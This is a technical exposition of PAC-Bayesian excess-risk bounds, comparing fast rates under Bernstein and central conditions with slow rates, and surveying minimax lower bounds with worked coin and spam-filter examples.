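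The biased coin with ε = 0.05 has E[X] = 0.1 and K = 10. At t = 0.05, the exact value of E[exp(−tX)] is 0.99625, and the bound is only slightly larger at 0.99628. The condition fails for the two spam filters with equal risks, and, as one would expect, E[exp(−tX)] = 0.98 + 0.02·cosh(t) exceeds 1 for every t > 0.

### From one predictor to every posterior

The excess losses of θ on the sample add up to n·(r(θ) − r(θ*)). Because the observations are independent, the exponential moment of the sum is the product of n equal factors. With t = λ/n, this gives

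E[exp(h(θ))] ≤ 1, where h(θ) = λ·[c·(R(θ) − R(θ*)) − (r(θ) − r(θ*))].

The inequality holds for each fixed θ, with the expectation taken over samples, so it also holds on average over θ drawn from the prior. The prior doesn't depend on the data, so the order of the two averages doesn't matter, and the prior average of exp(h) has an expectation of at most 1 over samples.

The posterior depends on the data, so this argument does not apply to it directly. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality makes the connection. For any function h and any distribution ρ,

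E_ρ[h] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(h)],

where the subscript shows which distribution θ comes from. To prove it, rewrite the average under π as an average under ρ. This gives E_π[exp(h)] ≥ E_ρ[exp(h − ln(ρ/π))], and by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of the right-hand side is at least E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π).

The last ingredient is Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Applied to E_π[exp(h)], it shows that ln E_π[exp(h)] ≤ ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ. This event involves only the prior and the sample. When it occurs, every posterior satisfies

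c·(R(ρ) − R(θ*)) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + D/λ.

Setting λ = n/(2K) gives t = 1/(2K), which is at most 1, so g(t) is at most g(1) = e − 2, about 0.72. Hence c is at least 1 − 0.72/2 = 0.64, which is more than 1/2, and D/λ equals 2KD/n. The left-hand side is nonnegative because θ* has the lowest risk in the class, so the right-hand side is nonnegative too. Dividing the right-hand side by c therefore at most doubles it, which completes the proof.

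The factor 2 is 1/c rounded up. The exact value is 1.56 for K = 1/2, 1.42 for K = 1 and 1.35 for K = 4, and it approaches 4/3 for large K. Other choices of λ change the balance between the empirical term and the term with D. If the posterior does at least as well as θ* on the sample, only the term with D matters, and for large K the best choice is close to λ = n/K, which gives about 2KD/n instead of 4KD/n. When the empirical term is positive, this choice multiplies it by about 2 instead of 4/3.

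### What the bound guarantees

The simplest application is to a finite class with a uniform prior and a posterior that puts all its mass on the predictor with the lowest empirical risk. Then r(ρ) ≤ r(θ*), so the bound reduces to 4KD/n. For a thousand filters and δ = 5%, D is about 9.9. If the label noise is 10% on every message and the class contains the Bayes classifier, then K = 1.25. With 10,000 messages, the chosen filter's excess risk is then at most 0.5 percentage points. With K = 50, the bound rises to 20 points and is of little use until the sample is much larger.

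The biased coin shows that the dependence on K is reasonable. With two predictors of equal prior weight and δ = 5%, D is about 3.7. For ε = 0.05, the wrong predictor has an excess risk of 0.1, so once 4KD/n falls below 0.1, the predictor with the lowest empirical risk must be the right one. This takes about 1,480 tosses, or D/ε² in general, which is the usual order of magnitude for detecting a bias of ε.

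### Why this is an oracle bound

The right-hand side contains r(θ*), the empirical risk of a predictor that we cannot identify without knowing the data distribution. Such results are called oracle bounds, and they compare a method's performance with that of the best predictor in the class. An empirical bound, such as the basic one, can instead be computed from the sample.

Alquier describes the corresponding step in his own proof as "almost an empirical inequality", with r(θ*) as the only obstacle. One can remove it by replacing r(θ*) with the lowest empirical risk in the class, which is never higher. If K is known, the result is a computable upper bound on the excess risk:

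R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ 2·[r(ρ) − min r + 2KD/n].

We can replace min r with any lower bound on it, which helps when the minimum is hard to find. Zero is always a valid lower bound, but it leaves all of r(ρ) in the bracket, and with noisy labels that term does not shrink to zero as the sample grows.

The other way to deal with r(θ*) is to choose a posterior for which the empirical term is provably small. Since the Gibbs posterior with the same λ minimises r(ρ) + KL(ρ‖π)/λ, its value is no larger than that of any competitor. If the prior gives θ* a positive probability π(θ*), one competitor is the distribution that puts all its mass on θ*. It has r(ρ) = r(θ*) and a KL divergence of ln(1/π(θ*)). For the Gibbs posterior, therefore,

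R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ (4K/n)·[ln(1/π(θ*)) + ln(1/δ)].

The right-hand side no longer involves the sample, and the bound shrinks like 1/n without any assumption about how well the posterior fits the data.

When the class is continuous, the prior usually gives a single point no mass, so the competitor has to be a distribution ρ′ that is concentrated near θ* and does not depend on the sample. Its empirical term r(ρ′) − r(θ*) can exceed its excess risk by chance, but applying the expansion above to exp(tX) shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical term is at most 3/2 times the excess risk of ρ′, plus ln(1/δ)/λ. The rate therefore still depends on how much prior mass lies near θ*.

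### Alquier's theorem

Alquier states the result as an average over samples. Let the losses lie in [0,C], let the Bernstein condition hold with β = 1 and constant K, and let ρ̂ be the Gibbs posterior with λ = n/max(2K, C). His Theorem 4.3 is

E[R(ρ̂)] − R(θ*) ≤ 2·inf_ρ {R(ρ) − R(θ*) + max(2K, C)·KL(ρ‖π)/n},

where the expectation is over samples and the infimum is over all distributions on the class. With C = 1, the maximum plays the same role as the requirement K ≥ 1/2.

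The proof differs from the one above only at the end. If the exponential of a random variable has a mean of at most 1, then by Jensen's inequality the variable has a mean of at most zero. Using this in place of Markov's inequality removes the ln(1/δ) term. The Gibbs posterior minimises the remaining expression on each sample. The average of these minima is at most the minimum of the averages, and averaging over samples replaces every r with R.

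For M predictors with a uniform prior, concentrating ρ on θ* bounds the average excess risk by 2·max(2K, C)·(ln M)/n. In the example with a thousand filters and K = 1.25, this bound is 0.35 percentage points, compared with the 0.5-point bound that holds with 95% probability. The bound on the average alone gives a much weaker guarantee for a single sample. Since the excess risk cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits it to 20 times its average with 95% probability, which here is at most 7 points.

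The infimum also makes the theorem easy to use with continuous parameters. Suppose that the prior is uniform on a ball of radius B in d dimensions and that moving the parameter by some distance changes the loss by at most L times that distance. Let ρ be uniform on a ball of radius 1/n around θ*, assuming that this small ball fits inside the large one. Its excess risk is at most L/n, and its KL divergence is d·ln(Bn). The theorem then gives

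E[R(ρ̂)] − R(θ*) ≤ (2/n)·[L + max(2K, C)·d·ln(Bn)],

which is of order (d ln n)/n. Alquier obtains the same order for a Gaussian prior, with an additional term for the squared distance of θ* from the prior's centre.

His proof has two small flaws, neither of which affects the theorem. He defines g(0) = 1, but the limit of g at 0 is 1/2. He also uses a form of Bernstein's inequality that requires the centred variable −X + E[X] to be at most C, but this variable can exceed C by as much as the excess risk. Expanding exp(−tX) without centring, as above, avoids this second problem and gives the same final inequality.

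### Exponents below one

For β < 1, the variance term is K·t²g(t)·(E[X])^β. When the excess risk E[X] is small enough, this term is larger than any fixed multiple of t·E[X], so the excess risk can offset only part of it.

Write a for E[X], and take t ≤ 1 so that g(t) ≤ 1. If a is at least (2Kt)^(1/(1−β)), then K·t·a^β is at most a/2, and the excess risk absorbs the variance term as before. If a is smaller, K·t·a^β is at most half of (2Kt)^(1/(1−β)). In either case

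K·t·a^β ≤ a/2 + (1/2)·(2Kt)^(1/(1−β)).

The remaining steps of the proof do not change, and with t = λ/n they lead to

R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ 2·[r(ρ) − r(θ*)] + 2D/λ + (2Kλ/n)^(1/(1−β)).

The last term is the part of the variance that was not absorbed. It grows with λ, while the complexity term falls. Setting D/λ equal to the last term and solving for their common value gives D/λ = (2KD/n)^(1/(2−β)). The bound becomes

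R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ 2·[r(ρ) − r(θ*)] + 3·(2KD/n)^(1/(2−β)),

so the rate is of order (KD/n)^(1/(2−β)). (This choice of λ satisfies t ≤ 1 whenever D ≤ n and K ≥ 1/2.) For β = 1/2, halving the bound takes about 2.8 times as many observations.

The best λ now grows like n^(1/(2−β)), more slowly than the sample size n. As in the basic bound, it depends on D, which an analyst can replace with an upper limit. For M predictors with a uniform prior, ln M + ln(1/δ) is such a limit.

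Alquier writes the rate as n^(−κ/(2κ−1)) with κ = 1/β, which is the same exponent. He credits Catoni with proving PAC-Bayesian bounds of this order for classification, and notes that the rate is minimax optimal. This means no method can achieve a better order on every problem that satisfies the condition.

### The central condition

The variance enters the proof only as a means of bounding E[exp(−tX)]. Leaving out that step gives an inequality that requires no condition on the variance. For η > 0, define the annealed excess risk of θ as

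A_η(θ) = −(1/η)·ln E[exp(−ηX)].

The steps with the prior, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality and Markov's inequality then show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

E_ρ[A_η(θ)] ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + D/(ηn).

Grünwald and Mehta (2016), in *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions*, attribute this result to Tong Zhang and build their whole theory on it. The right-hand side has the form of a fast bound for any fixed η. But the left-hand side involves A_η(θ), which is never larger than the excess risk and can be negative, so the inequality does not by itself bound the excess risk. For the two filters with equal risks, A_η(θ) is negative for every η.

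The central condition of van Erven and colleagues excludes negative values. It requires that, for some η > 0,

E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ 1 for every θ in the class.

When θ is a probability density and the loss is the negative log-likelihood, exp(−X) is the likelihood ratio of θ to θ*. If θ* is the true density, this ratio has a mean of at most 1, so the condition holds with η = 1. Van Erven and colleagues cite Jonathan Li's result that the condition also holds with η = 1 for any convex set of densities, even one that does not contain the true density.

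At η itself, the annealed excess risk can be zero for a predictor that is worse than θ*. For the coin with ε = 0.05, the condition holds up to η = ln(0.55/0.45), about 0.2, where E[exp(−ηX)] is exactly 1. At half this value, however, the annealed excess risk is 0.05, half of the true excess risk of 0.1. A lemma of Grünwald and Mehta shows that this is typical. For losses in [0,1] it implies that E[X] ≤ (2 + η)·A_{η/2}(θ) under the central condition. Every posterior therefore satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

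R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ (2 + η)·[r(ρ) − r(θ*) + 2D/(ηn)].

With η = 1/K this is almost the bound at the start of the section.

For bounded losses the central condition and the Bernstein condition with β = 1 are equivalent up to constants, and the expansion of the exponential shows this in both directions. If the Bernstein condition holds with K ≥ 1, then at t = 1/K the coefficient c equals 1 − g(1/K), which is positive, so the central condition holds with η = 1/K. For the converse, X ≤ 1 implies that −ηX is at least −η, and hence

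E[exp(−ηX)] ≥ 1 − η·E[X] + η²g(−η)·E[X²].

If the left-hand side is at most 1, then E[X²] ≤ E[X]/(η·g(−η)). For η ≤ 1, g(−η) is at least 1/e, so the Bernstein condition holds with K = e/η. In the coin example, η = 0.2 gives K = 13.5, while the true value is 10.

The equivalence theorem of van Erven and colleagues is more general and has looser constants. It also covers exponents below one, by allowing a slack ε:

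E[exp(−ηX)] ≤ exp(ηε), with η = v(ε).

The function v specifies how small η must be for a given slack ε. A Bernstein exponent β corresponds to a v proportional to ε^(1−β), which again gives the rate n^(−1/(2−β)). The slack corresponds to the part of the variance that the excess risk could not absorb in the derivation above.

### Unbounded losses and the witness condition

Both directions of the equivalence use the fact that X lies between −1 and 1. Without such limits, either condition can hold while the other fails. In Van Erven and colleagues' normal mean problem, for example, the central condition holds with η = 1, but no K satisfies the Bernstein condition. This happens because very large positive values of X increase E[X²] but decrease E[exp(−ηX)].

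With heavy tails, the Bernstein condition can hold even though the central condition fails. Van Erven and colleagues consider estimating a mean in [−1,1] under squared loss when the density of the outcome z falls off like 1/z⁶. If the fourth moment is at most A, the Bernstein condition holds with K = 4√A + 1. But E[exp(−ηX)] is infinite for every η > 0 and every prediction other than the true mean, so the central condition fails.

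For unbounded losses, the central condition is also not sufficient for a fast bound on the excess risk. Grünwald and Mehta illustrate this with a fair coin and the negative log-likelihood as the loss. The class contains every probability q of heads, including the true one, so the central condition holds with η = 1. If all n tosses come up tails, the maximum likelihood estimate is q = 0, which has infinite excess risk. This outcome has positive probability for every n, so the estimate's expected excess risk is always infinite.

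As q goes to zero, the excess risk −(1/2)·ln(4q(1 − q)) grows without limit, but the annealed excess risk at η = 1/2 only approaches ln 2, about 0.69. A bound on the annealed excess risk therefore cannot rule out a predictor with a very large risk.

The witness condition of Grünwald and Mehta excludes such cases. It requires constants u > 0 and 0 < c ≤ 1 such that every θ satisfies

E[X·1(X ≤ u)] ≥ c·E[X],

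where this c is unrelated to the coefficient in the derivation. If θ is worse than θ*, at least a fraction c of its excess risk must come from observations on which the excess loss is at most u. The sample then has a reasonable chance of containing evidence against θ. Losses in [0,1] always satisfy the condition with u = c = 1, which explains why it plays no part in the bounded case.

Their lemma says that if the central condition holds with parameter η̄ and the witness condition with u and c, then for every η below η̄

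E[X] ≤ [(1 + ηu)/(c·(1 − η/η̄))]·A_η(θ).

Substituting this into the inequality for the annealed excess risk gives a fast bound. In the coin example, restricting q to between 1% and 99% caps the excess loss at ln 50, about 3.9, so the witness condition holds with u = 3.9 and c = 1. With η̄ = 1 and η = 1/2, the excess risk is at most 5.9 times its annealed version.

The witness condition is much weaker than boundedness. For regression with bounded predictions, Grünwald and Mehta need only a uniform limit on the second moment of the outcome given the inputs, so the losses can have heavy tails. Heavy tails can still violate the central condition, as they do for the density 1/z⁶. Grünwald and Mehta therefore also prove bounds under a weaker version of that condition, but these bounds hold only on average over samples.

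### Sequential decisions

The derivation multiplies n exponential moments, which requires independent observations. A learner that chooses which labels to request, or which advertisement to show, influences the data it receives later. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, Futami and Fujisawa (2026) adapt the argument to this setting, using mutual information instead of the KL divergence.

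The average of KL(ρ‖π) over samples is smallest when the prior π equals the average posterior. This minimum is the mutual information between the sample and the predictor, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other.

In their proof, the environment draws two observations each round, and swapping them would not change their joint distribution given the past. A fair coin determines which one the learner sees. The other is a hidden test point that exists only in the proof. After the learner updates its predictor in round i, let X_i be the predictor's excess loss on the first observation of the pair, relative to a fixed comparator. If the learner overfits, X_i tends to be lower when the coin selected that observation. The mutual information I_i between X_i and the coin, given the past and the current pair, measures this dependence.

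Let V be the average expected excess loss on the hidden observations and T the average on those the learner saw. The theorem assumes that V ≥ 0, that |X_i| ≤ 1, and that the average of E[X_i²] is at most K·V. The last of these is a Bernstein condition averaged over rounds. For 0 < t < 3 with a positive coefficient on the left, Futami and Fujisawa prove that

(1 − K·t/(1 − t/3))·V ≤ T + (2/(tn))·(I_1 + … + I_n).

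The proof applies the Donsker–Varadhan inequality in each round, bounds an exponential moment by a second moment, and absorbs that second moment into V. Choosing t = 1/(2K + 1/3) makes the coefficient on the left 1/2, which gives

V ≤ 2T + (8·(K + 1/6)/n)·(I_1 + … + I_n).

If the excess losses lie between −b and b, the 1/6 becomes b/6. If they lie between 0 and 1 and T is at most V, the condition holds with K = 1 and the coefficient is 28/3. The PAC-Bayesian bound has the same form, with 4KD in place of 8(K + 1/6) times the total information. The sequential bound contains no ln(1/δ) because it holds only on average.

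The rate depends on how fast the sum of the I_i grows with n. Each I_i can be as large as ln 2, and if it is that large in every round, the bound exceeds 5.5·K and guarantees nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a learner estimates a threshold while its past estimates determine where new data appear. The mutual information between the full sample and the final estimate is infinite, but the sum of the I_i grows only like ln n, so the bound is of order (ln n)/n.

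For bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the option it chose, Futami and Fujisawa could not apply the theorem directly and had to bound the second moment separately. They show that the total expected loss relative to always choosing the best option is at most a constant times √(mT·(ln m)/Δ), where m is the number of options, T is the number of rounds and Δ is the gap between the best option and the next. Earlier PAC-Bayesian analyses gave a bound of order m^(1/3)·T^(2/3). The new bound on the loss per round still shrinks like 1/√T, and the tuning that achieves it requires knowing Δ.

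## Deriving the bound when the condition is dropped

Without the Bernstein condition, a relative bound still holds, but it contains an extra term for sampling noise. Fix λ > 0. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior ρ satisfies

R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + λ/(2n) + D/λ.

At the best λ, the last two terms sum to √(2D/n), which is a slow rate. The bound assumes only that the losses lie in [0,1] and that the observations are independent draws from one distribution.

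### Where the two proofs part

Both proofs need an upper limit on E[exp(−tX)], where X is the excess loss and t = λ/n. In the fast derivation, expanding the exponential gave

E[exp(−tX)] ≤ 1 − t·E[X] + t²g(t)·E[X²].

The derivation used the Bernstein condition only in the next line, to replace E[X²] with K·E[X]. Without the condition, we know only that E[X²] ≤ 1, because X lies between −1 and 1. The variance term can then be as large as t²g(t), however small the excess risk is.

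Hoeffding's lemma gives a slightly better constant. For a variable X with values between a and b,

E[exp(t(E[X] − X))] ≤ exp(t²(b − a)²/8).

Here b − a = 2, so

E[exp(−tX)] ≤ exp(−t·E[X] + t²/2).

The remaining steps are the same as before, but with

h(θ) = λ·[R(θ) − R(θ*) − (r(θ) − r(θ*))] − λ²/(2n).

They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, E_ρ[h] ≤ D for every posterior. Dividing by λ gives the bound.

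The noise term λ/(2n) doesn't depend on the excess risk, so the excess risk can't absorb it. The noise term and D/λ are equal when λ = √(2nD), and each is then √(D/(2n)). In the fast derivation, λ could grow in proportion to n.

Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, state the contrast in a more general form. Under what they call a Hoeffding assumption, the exponential moment, averaged over the prior, is at most exp(f(λ,n)), where f is typically of order λ²/n. Their risk bound then contains f/λ as an added term, which does not shrink if λ is proportional to n. Under their Bernstein assumption, the averaged moment is at most the prior average of exp(g(λ,n)·(R(θ) − R(θ*))). Here g only changes the coefficient of the excess risk, and the bound holds as long as g is smaller than λ. Because both assumptions concern averages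 over the prior, they can also hold for some unbounded losses if the prior has light enough tails.

### What the slow bound does not require

Hoeffding's lemma does not use the fact that θ* has the lowest risk. The slow bound therefore holds for any comparator fixed before seeing the data, such as the spam filter already in service. The excess risk can then be negative, which the Bernstein condition rules out because E[X²] cannot be negative.

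The slow bound also does not require a value for K, so an analyst can compute it from the sample alone by replacing r(θ*) with the lowest empirical risk in the class. The fast bound can be computed this way only if K is known.

On the other hand, as with the basic bound, subtracting the comparator gains nothing when the proof ignores the variance. Alquier obtains the same √(2D/n), with ln(2/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), by using the basic bound in both directions, once for the Gibbs posterior and once for the distribution he compares it with. When the comparator is a single fixed predictor, treating the two risks separately is even slightly better. The basic bound limits R(ρ) − r(ρ), and Hoeffding's inequality for θ* alone limits r(θ*) − R(θ*). Allowing each a failure probability of δ/2, and using the best λ, we get

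R(ρ) − R(θ*) ≤ r(ρ) − r(θ*) + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2/δ))/(2n)) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For a thousand filters with equal prior weight, 10,000 messages and δ = 5%, the last two terms add up to 3.7 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for the slow relative bound. The slow relative bound is still easier to compare with the fast bound, because their proofs differ in one line.

### Fixing λ in advance or using a grid

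The slow bound holds with probability 1 − δ for one value of λ at a time, and the best value, √(2nD), depends on the data through D. If D has a known upper limit, as it does for a finite class with a uniform prior, the analyst can use that limit to set λ.

In other cases, the analyst usually fixes a grid of m values of λ before seeing the data and applies the bound to each with failure probability δ/m. All m bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst may use the smallest. Using the grid adds ln m to D. Alquier compares two grids. The whole numbers from 1 to n add ln n, which is 9.2 for 10,000 observations and almost doubles a complexity of 10. The powers of e between 1 and n add only about ln ln n. For 10,000 observations there are ten such powers, which add 2.3.

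The coarser grid can miss the best λ, but the bound is not very sensitive to λ. If λ is too large or too small by a factor s, the sum of the last two terms grows by a factor of (s + 1/s)/2. If the best λ lies within the range of the grid, some power of e is within a factor of 1.65 of it, so the sum grows by at most 13%. For n = 10,000 and D = 10, the bound rises from 0.045 to 0.051 with the powers of e and to 0.062 with the whole numbers.

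The fast bound avoids this cost if K is known, because λ = n/(2K) does not depend on D.

### Comparing the bounds at a given sample size

Let n = 10,000 and D = 10, and suppose the posterior does at least as well as θ* on the sample, so the empirical term is at most zero. The slow bound is then √(2D/n) = 0.045. The fast bound is 4KD/n, which is 0.004 for K = 1 but 0.08 for K = 20. So when the Bernstein condition holds with K = 20, the bound derived from it is almost twice as large as the slow bound, which does not use the condition.

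Setting the two expressions equal gives the sample size at which they cross:

4KD/n = √(2D/n), so n = 8K²D.

Below this sample size, the fast bound is no better than the slow one. At this sample size, the two values of λ, n/(2K) and √(2nD), are equal, and both bounds equal 1/(2K).

| K | Fast bound at n = 10,000 | Crossover n = 8K²D | Both bounds at the crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 80 | 0.5 |
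| 5 | 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 32,000 | 0.025 |
| 50 | 0.2 | 200,000 | 0.01 |

All rows use D = 10. In classification, when every message has the same label noise and the hypothesis class contains the Bayes classifier, K = 5 corresponds to 40% noise and K = 50 to 49%.

The factor 8 comes partly from the simple choice λ = n/(2K). With λ near n/K, the fast bound is about 2KD/n when the empirical term is at most zero. The crossover then falls to about 2K²D, or 8,000 observations for K = 20, which still scales with K². A positive empirical term raises the crossover, because its coefficient is 2 in the fast bound as stated and 1 in the slow bound.

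Both bounds hold for every posterior, so an analyst who knows K can give each a failure probability of δ/2 and report the smaller bound. Halving δ adds ln 2, or about 0.7, to D.

For exponents β between 0 and 1, the rate is of order (D/n)^(1/(2−β)). With D = 10 and all constants omitted, this gives:

| n | β = 0 | β = 1/2 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.046 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
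| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.0022 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0032 | 0.00046 | 0.00001 |

The constants can cancel much of the apparent gain. For β = 1/2 and K = 1, the bound derived earlier is 3·(2D/n)^(2/3), which equals 0.048 at n = 10,000. This is slightly worse than the slow bound, although the table suggests a threefold improvement. The intermediate bound becomes tighter than the slow one only at about 14,600 observations.

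### A coin that is almost fair

The proof uses only the range of X, but the biased coin shows that a better proof would not remove the slow rate. In this example, Y is 1 with probability 1/2 + ε, and the constant prediction 0 has an excess risk of 2ε relative to the constant 1. The sample favours the constant 0 whenever fewer than half of the tosses come up 1.

For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.005, the expected number of ones is 5,050 and the standard deviation is 50. The count falls below 5,000 about 16% of the time, and in those samples the prediction with the lower empirical risk has a true risk one percentage point higher than the other prediction. If ε = 1/(2√n), the expected number of ones exceeds n/2 by one standard deviation at every sample size, so the excess risk is 1/√n with a probability of about 16%.

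No other rule for choosing between the two predictions avoids this. Consider one coin that shows 1 with probability 50.5% and another that shows 1 with probability 49.5%. By symmetry, a majority vote picks the worse prediction about 16% of the time on each. It picks the prediction that suits the coin under which the observed sample is more likely, so no rule has a lower sum of the two error probabilities, and any rule that errs less often on one coin must err more often on the other. The same argument applies to a posterior that divides its weight between the predictions. On at least one of the coins, it puts an average weight of at least 16% on the worse prediction, so its average excess risk is at least 0.16 percentage points.

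The example also shows roughly how much the constants in the slow bound could improve. With 10,000 tosses and 2ε = 0.0164, the majority vote is wrong slightly more than 5% of the time. A bound that depends only on n and D, and that holds with 95% probability for every coin, must therefore be at least 1.64 percentage points. For two predictions with equal prior weight, D is about 3.7 and the slow bound is 2.7 percentage points.

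This is consistent with the fast bound. The coin has constant K = 1/(2ε), which equals √n when ε = 1/(2√n). The fast bound, 4KD/n, then becomes 4D/√n, so it shrinks only at the slow rate for these coins.

### Lower bounds for larger classes

With more predictors to choose from, the unavoidable error grows. For classifiers, the usual measure of richness is the VC dimension V, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk bounds for statistical learning*, study distributions for which the Bayes classifier belongs to the class and the margin is at least h everywhere. They prove that for V ≥ 2 and n ≥ V, every method that picks a classifier from the class has, for some such distribution, an average excess risk of at least a constant times

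min(V/(nh), √(V/n)).

The first expression is the fast rate with K = 1/h, and the second is the slow rate. They cross at h = √(V/n), or equivalently n = K²V. The upper bounds cross at n = 8K²D, which is the same up to the constant, with D in place of V. When the margin is smaller than √(V/n), the margin condition does not change the order of the best achievable risk. With V = 10 and 10,000 messages, this happens for margins below about 3%.

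The construction is like having V coins. Suppose there are V equally common kinds of message, and the class can label them in every possible way. Each kind is spam with probability (1 + h)/2 or (1 − h)/2, and a sample contains about n/V messages of each kind. If h = √(V/n), the majority of the sampled labels for each kind favours the less likely label about 16% of the time, as with a single coin. Each such error adds h to the excess risk on that kind, so the total excess risk is of order h = √(V/n). If h is larger, the difficult case has V rare kinds that each appear only about 1/h² times in the sample, while the remaining messages have certain labels. The rare kinds then make up a fraction V/(nh²) of all messages, and multiplying by h gives an excess risk of order V/(nh).

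Massart and Nédélec also show that empirical risk minimisation nearly achieves these rates. For h above √(V/n), its average excess risk is at most a constant times (V/(nh))·(1 + ln(nh²/V)). The logarithm is unnecessary if the class consists of all possible labellings of V points. But for half-spaces in d ≥ 2 dimensions, they prove a lower bound that contains the same logarithm, with d in place of V and an extra factor 1 − h. So in a bound of the form 4KD/n for half-spaces, D must include a logarithm of this kind.

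Earlier lower bounds measured the difficulty of a problem by the risk of the best classifier, R(θ*), instead of the margin. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) showed that reaching a given accuracy can take many more observations when this risk is positive than when it is zero. The corresponding lower bound on the average excess risk is of order √(R(θ*)·V/n). Massart and Nédélec point out that the worst distributions in that analysis have labels arbitrarily close to a coin toss, so label noise alone does not force this slow rate. If every label is wrong with probability 25%, the best risk is 0.25 but the margin is 0.5. With V = 10 and n = 10,000, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the rate based on the best risk is then 0.016 and the rate based on the margin is 0.002.

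Explicit constants for lower bounds of this type appear in Audibert (2009), in *Fast learning rates in statistical inference through aggregation*. For any class of classifiers with V ≥ 2, some distribution forces an average excess risk of at least (1/8)·√(V/n) once n is at least of the order of V. This constant is more than a thousand times larger than in some earlier bounds. He also proves that for the absolute loss, scaled to [0,1], there are sets of M predictors for which no method can guarantee an average excess risk below

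(1/8)·√(⌊log₂ M⌋/n),

where ⌊·⌋ rounds down to a whole number. For M = 1,000 and n = 10,000, this is 0.4 percentage points. The average version of the slow bound for the Gibbs posterior, √((ln M)/(2n)) in Alquier, is 1.9 points, so for such sets the true value lies within a factor of about five.

Audibert notes that his lower bounds also apply to randomised methods, such as drawing a predictor from a posterior. They apply even to methods that may return a predictor from outside the class. For squared loss, however, returning a predictor from outside a finite class can restore the fast rate.

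### A slow rate without label noise

The labels in the examples so far are noisy, but the slow rate can also occur when the outcome is an exact function of the input. Let x be uniform on [0,1], let the outcome be Y = x, and let the class contain only the constants 0 and 1, with squared loss. Both constants have a risk of 1/3. If we move the outcome slightly towards 1 by setting Y = (1 − s)x + s for a small s > 0, the constant 1 becomes the better prediction. The excess loss of the constant 0 is then 2Y − 1, which has mean s and a variance close to 1/3.

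With 10,000 observations, the average of this excess loss has a standard error of about 0.0058. If s is also 0.0058, the constant 0 has the lower average loss in about 16% of samples. The only randomness is in which values of x are sampled.

Mendelson (2008), in *Lower Bounds for the Empirical Minimization Algorithm*, proves that this happens much more generally. Suppose the loss is squared loss and the class is small enough to satisfy a uniform version of the central limit theorem. Suppose also that two functions in the class are both best approximations of a target T but have different losses. Let f* be one of them, and move the target to (1 − s)T + s·f*, with s of order 1/√n. For large enough n, empirical risk minimisation then has an excess risk of at least c/√n with probability at least 1/12, where c depends on the class and the target but not on n.

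The proof has to rule out that some third function in the class does well on the sample and is also nearly as good as f*. It combines two events:

- With probability at least 1/4, the other minimiser beats f* on the sample by at least a constant times 1/√n. Its expected excess loss is only of order s, while the variance of its excess loss stays above a positive constant, so the central limit theorem gives this probability.
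- With probability at least 5/6, every function whose excess risk is below c/√n has an empirical risk close to that of f*, and so none of them can match the other minimiser on the sample.

The two events occur together with probability at least 1/4 + 5/6 − 1 = 1/12. When they do, the function with the lowest empirical risk has an excess risk of at least c/√n.

This result concerns one algorithm, but Mendelson also quotes a theorem of Wee Sun Lee, Peter Bartlett and Robert Williamson for noisy outcomes that covers every algorithm that picks a function from the class. If some bounded outcome has two different best approximations in a compact class, no such algorithm can guarantee a rate better than 1/√n for all outcomes in the same range. They also argued that every compact non-convex class has such an outcome, but Mendelson notes that this part of the proof is incorrect. In both theorems,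 the slow rate comes from the near-tie, not the size of the class, and two functions are enough to produce it.

### The objection that every finite class satisfies the condition

For a fixed distribution, a finite class with a single best predictor always satisfies the Bernstein condition with β = 1. The slow rate can still matter in practice, even though exact ties hardly ever occur, because the constant in the condition can be large when another predictor's risk is close to the best.

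For a fixed distribution, the excess risk eventually falls very quickly. The table shows the average excess risk of the majority vote for three coins, in percentage points. The last row gives the largest value over all coins at each sample size.

| Coin | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 | n = 100,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 0.007 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| ε = 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.16 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
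| ε = 0.0005 | 0.049 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.016 |
| Worst coin | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.054 | 0.017 |

For each coin, the average excess risk hardly changes until n is of the order of 1/ε², and then it drops faster than 1/n. The last row shrinks like 1/√n because the worst coin gets closer to fair as the sample grows. Mendelson makes the same observation about his construction, where the rate for each fixed target is better than 1/√n if the class is small enough, but the worst target changes with the sample size.

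The objection therefore doesn't account for an analyst who does not know the distribution. Such an analyst needs a single K for all the possible distributions, and no single K works for those arbitrarily close to a tie. Mendelson cites a result that bounds K for squared loss. On the line from f* through the target, let q be the factor by which the distance from f* can increase before the line reaches a target with tied minimisers. The Bernstein constant K is then at most a fixed multiple of q/(q − 1), which tends to infinity as q approaches 1. In the example without label noise, q/(q − 1) equals 1/s, and K itself is about 1/(3s).

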